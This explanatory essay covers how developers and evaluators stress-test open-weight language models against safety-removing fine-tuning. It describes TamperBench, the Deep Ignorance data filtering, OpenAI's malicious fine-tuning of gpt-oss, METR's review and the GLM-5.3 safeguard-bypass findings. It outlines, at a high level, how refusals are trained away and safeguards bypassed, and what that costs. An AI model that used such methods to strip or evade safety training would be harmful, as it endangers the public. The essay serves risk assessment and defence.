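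TamperBench makes it harder for a defence to look good through luck or carelessly chosen settings. But 40 trials are still a small sample, and these experiments test whether a model will answer harmful requests, not whether an attacker could teach it something new. Kuo, Smith and Yadav got past defences against fine-tuning with simpler changes that required no fine-tuning (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, May 2026).

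### The attacker budget as part of the result

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover an hour-long attack or explosives. A claim about a model's resistance to attack should likewise state the attacks tested, the number of steps, the data and the number of attempts.

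*Deep Ignorance* reports the largest fine-tuning budget that a language model has withstood: 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien, Casper and their co-authors had filtered that subject out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can bring knowledge back after unlearning, but it didn't do so in these models.

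The developers ran these tests themselves, however, and TAR's history is a reason to wait for independent tests. The main experiment used four fine-tuning runs at a single training speed. It was very long but, unlike TamperBench, did not search for good settings.

It is also unclear whether needing 10,000 fine-tuning steps would deter anyone, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack would cost perhaps tens of dollars. O'Brien and his co-authors largely concede this, writing that someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and expertise to run thousands more.

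They think the data may be the main obstacle. They took their attack data from a set of tests and documents that cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This is a rough guess, because the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, while dangerous material could be harder to assemble than the harmless stand-in used for research. Nobody has measured how the effort put into a dataset affects the strength of the attack.

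Data is hardly an obstacle to removing refusals. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the safety-trained model itself generated the harmful examples needed to undo its safety training.

An attacker may also avoid retraining by putting the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biological threats when O'Brien and his co-authors supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the models' activations on hazardous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences held when an attacker combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

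The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result is less alarming than it may sound. Finding the right papers and combining them over a long project is much harder. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. They say the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

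### Four kinds of attacker

How large a budget an evaluator should assume depends on who might attack. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguishes four kinds of actor:

| Attacker | Resources and methods |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and use published jailbreaks, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Have a single server and public tools for fine-tuning and editing models |
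| Professional teams | Can fine-tune all the weights, build agents around the model and optimise the whole system |
| Well-resourced actors | Have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own team |

The same attack can belong to different rows depending on the model. One server is enough to fine-tune a model with eight billion weights, but the largest open-weight models require substantial computing power and expertise even to run. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from frontier models lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

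These groups are not independent, though, because ordinary users can download what a professional team has modified, and the cost of the attack then falls only once. Suppose the data for an attack cost $50,000 and 1,000 people downloaded the modified model. That would be $50 each, so an expense that would stop nearly all of them individually offers little protection if one group is willing to pay it and share. (Users would still need hardware able to run the model, and some well-resourced actors would surely prefer to keep their version to themselves.)

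An evaluator should therefore base the budget on the most capable group likely to publish a modified model, even if the typical attacker is much weaker. Tse and colleagues go further, saying that developers should assess what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning. None of the experiments above tests an attacker with those resources. TamperBench's main tests only cover models with up to eight billion weights. The attackers in *Deep Ignorance* had only a research dataset, while a well-resourced actor might have private data and specialists to prepare it.

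## What have evaluations of real open-weight releases found?

OpenAI came closer to simulating a well-resourced attacker before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect data in a dangerous field and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

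### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The team worked on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release, and mainly used reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests to remove its refusals. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on a general science test held up.

For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while answering questions, because OpenAI had found that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. They compared the resulting model with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

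| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (practical know-how that papers rarely spell out) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on the stages of making a biological threat) | Lower | Within noise of all three |
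| TroubleshootingBench (diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols) | Lower | Clearly higher |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. On debugging protocols, the model stayed below the experts, even though the team had built training data for that skill. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

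For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on those rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In five simulated networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints.

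The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the trained model in only 4% of cases. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points. They estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws on their own machines, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

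### Did gpt-oss reach "High", and did it add to what was available?

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below High too.

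This works only if the best attack OpenAI tried came close to the best one possible. The team also tried extra methods that achieved little, which is some evidence that it did. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short: their training data were limited, their agent software was simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They partly answer the last concern by comparing gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had trained on about twice as much biology data. After the team trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests.

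OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would help attackers more than existing open-weight models did, and concluded that it might add a little in biology without substantially advancing the frontier. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

### What METR could check

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method. One group was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. It saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results it saw came from o4-mini. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

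METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request and left its conclusions unchanged.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests that OpenAI was then using. OpenAI replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, reran all the models, and added protocols with planted errors to the training data. It also specified the resources it assumed an attacker would have, and reported results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed. OpenAI counts nine recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

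The definition of High is the one urgent item that METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but would not disclose them or explain how it had set them. This is a serious gap in the public case for the release. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is only a few points above o3. If it is, a slightly better attack could have pushed gpt-oss over it.

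METR also points out that OpenAI left better-funded actors out of its assumptions. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and then publish the new weights for others to build on.

### Measuring marginal risk

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases, because it would have little control over gpt-oss afterwards. Let W_new be the worst-case capability of the new model and W_old that of the best model already available. The release adds W_new − W_old. Evaluators know only the best scores they have obtained, L_new and L_old, and the error in their estimate is

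(W_new − W_old) − (L_new − L_old) = (W_new − L_new) − (W_old − L_old).

The right-hand side is the new model's elicitation gap minus the old model's. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but none of its rivals, so the rivals probably had the larger gap. That would make the right-hand side negative, meaning the study overestimated the marginal risk from gpt-oss, which it already found to be small. But a small marginal risk is less reassuring when nobody has measured how dangerous the existing models can become.

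The baseline also rises with each release, so additions that each look small can add up. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The cybersecurity baseline has been rising quickly. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used few networks.

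It matters which models count as "already available". Developers monitor the use of closed models and offer some only to selected partners, so an open-weight model that is only as capable as one of those could still add substantial risk.

### The usual practice

Few developers have published anything like the gpt-oss study. Casper and colleagues surveyed the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released foundation models in 2025, reading the documentation for each one's most popular model family. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported tampering evaluations. The survey covered only documentation, so other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard in the survey.

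The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026, but did not test a version with its refusals removed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

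How much this omission matters depends on the field. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). Removing refusals would hardly have raised its score on those tasks, so further training was the attack to try. In biology, the model declined some sensitive questions, although it answered more of them than the American models did. A version without refusals would probably have answered even more.

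### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.AI states in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

| Test (Z.AI's figures) | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
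| ExploitBench (building exploits from known flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |

This resembles a natural experiment in elicitation. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 in June, and an evaluator who tested it as released would have scored it in the low twenties on ExploitBench (CAISI's figure was 21.4). Yet the same base model could support a score of 54.4. The elicitation gap on this test was therefore at least about 30 points for an attacker with Z.AI's resources.

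Such an attacker is rare, however, because Z.AI had its own data and computers and the staff who had built the model. Its model card doesn't give the cost, and the 59 days don't measure the effort, since work on GLM-5.3 may have begun before GLM-5.2 came out. Z.AI doesn't say that it started from the published GLM-5.2 weights, which already included that model's post-training. An outsider would have had to start there, and might have found it easier or harder. So the comparison shows that further training could produce the capability, but it is weak evidence of what a criminal group could have achieved.

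It also casts some doubt on how evaluators train models for worst-case cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's training on hacking puzzles barely improved gpt-oss, whose main weaknesses were managing long tasks and using tools. Z.AI reports that as it scaled up post-training, hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, and GLM-5.3 improved at long programming tasks at the same time. If a lack of general skill at long tasks held these models back, fine-tuning on a small set of hacking problems will miss much of the available gain. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

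### The two-week hold and the later tests

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI delayed the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners tested the model first. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

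The model card reports no safety tests, including adversarial fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, say the company published the weights after completing safety evaluations, but they give no results. The partners may have tried fine-tuning the model, but neither document reports this.

Later outside tests support Z.AI's account of a large jump in ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the firm's strongest result from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

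Anthropic published the most critical assessment. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. Z.AI's figure of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 is much higher because it gives credit for partial progress. On a second test, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 zero.

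Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so an open-weight model nearly matched it on this one skill about four months later. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards costs about $1,200.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's, so it is worth looking for independent confirmation of its findings. There is plenty for the finding about capability. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues report, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The finding about safeguards depends more on Anthropic's own tests, though it fits CAISI's earlier observation that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits. Anthropic adds that the same attacks failed against its safeguarded Claude models, but it hosts Claude itself,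 so this is partly a comparison of hosted access with open-weight release.

The writer Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the level of risk, because nobody can monitor private copies and investigators may not learn which model an attacker used.

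### Rules for full, staged or suspended release

In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI set out how they think developers should make these decisions. Their framework calls worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight release. Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model and for likely modified versions, including maliciously fine-tuned ones | Release the weights in full |
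| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards by the developer and hosting sites | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber risk | Suspend or postpone release and re-evaluate |

A developer can't show that the condition for green holds by testing only the original model. Under the framework, developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change in post-training, which would include the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. The framework cites the GLM-5.3 release as an example of giving access in stages. That release gave defenders a little time, but it still ended in an ordinary public download.

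The framework gives no numerical cut-offs of its own. Developers using it weigh the model's capability, its likely attackers, the conditions in which people will use it and society's ability to absorb harm. This leaves room for judgement, but outsiders can't check a decision against a threshold they haven't seen, which was also METR's problem with OpenAI.

Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models beyond the frontier should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below it need only a simplified evaluation. If developers make that comparison using ordinary scores, they could give the lightest tests to a model with a large elicitation gap. For example, GLM-5.2 scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but its base model came close to matching Mythos Preview after more post-training.
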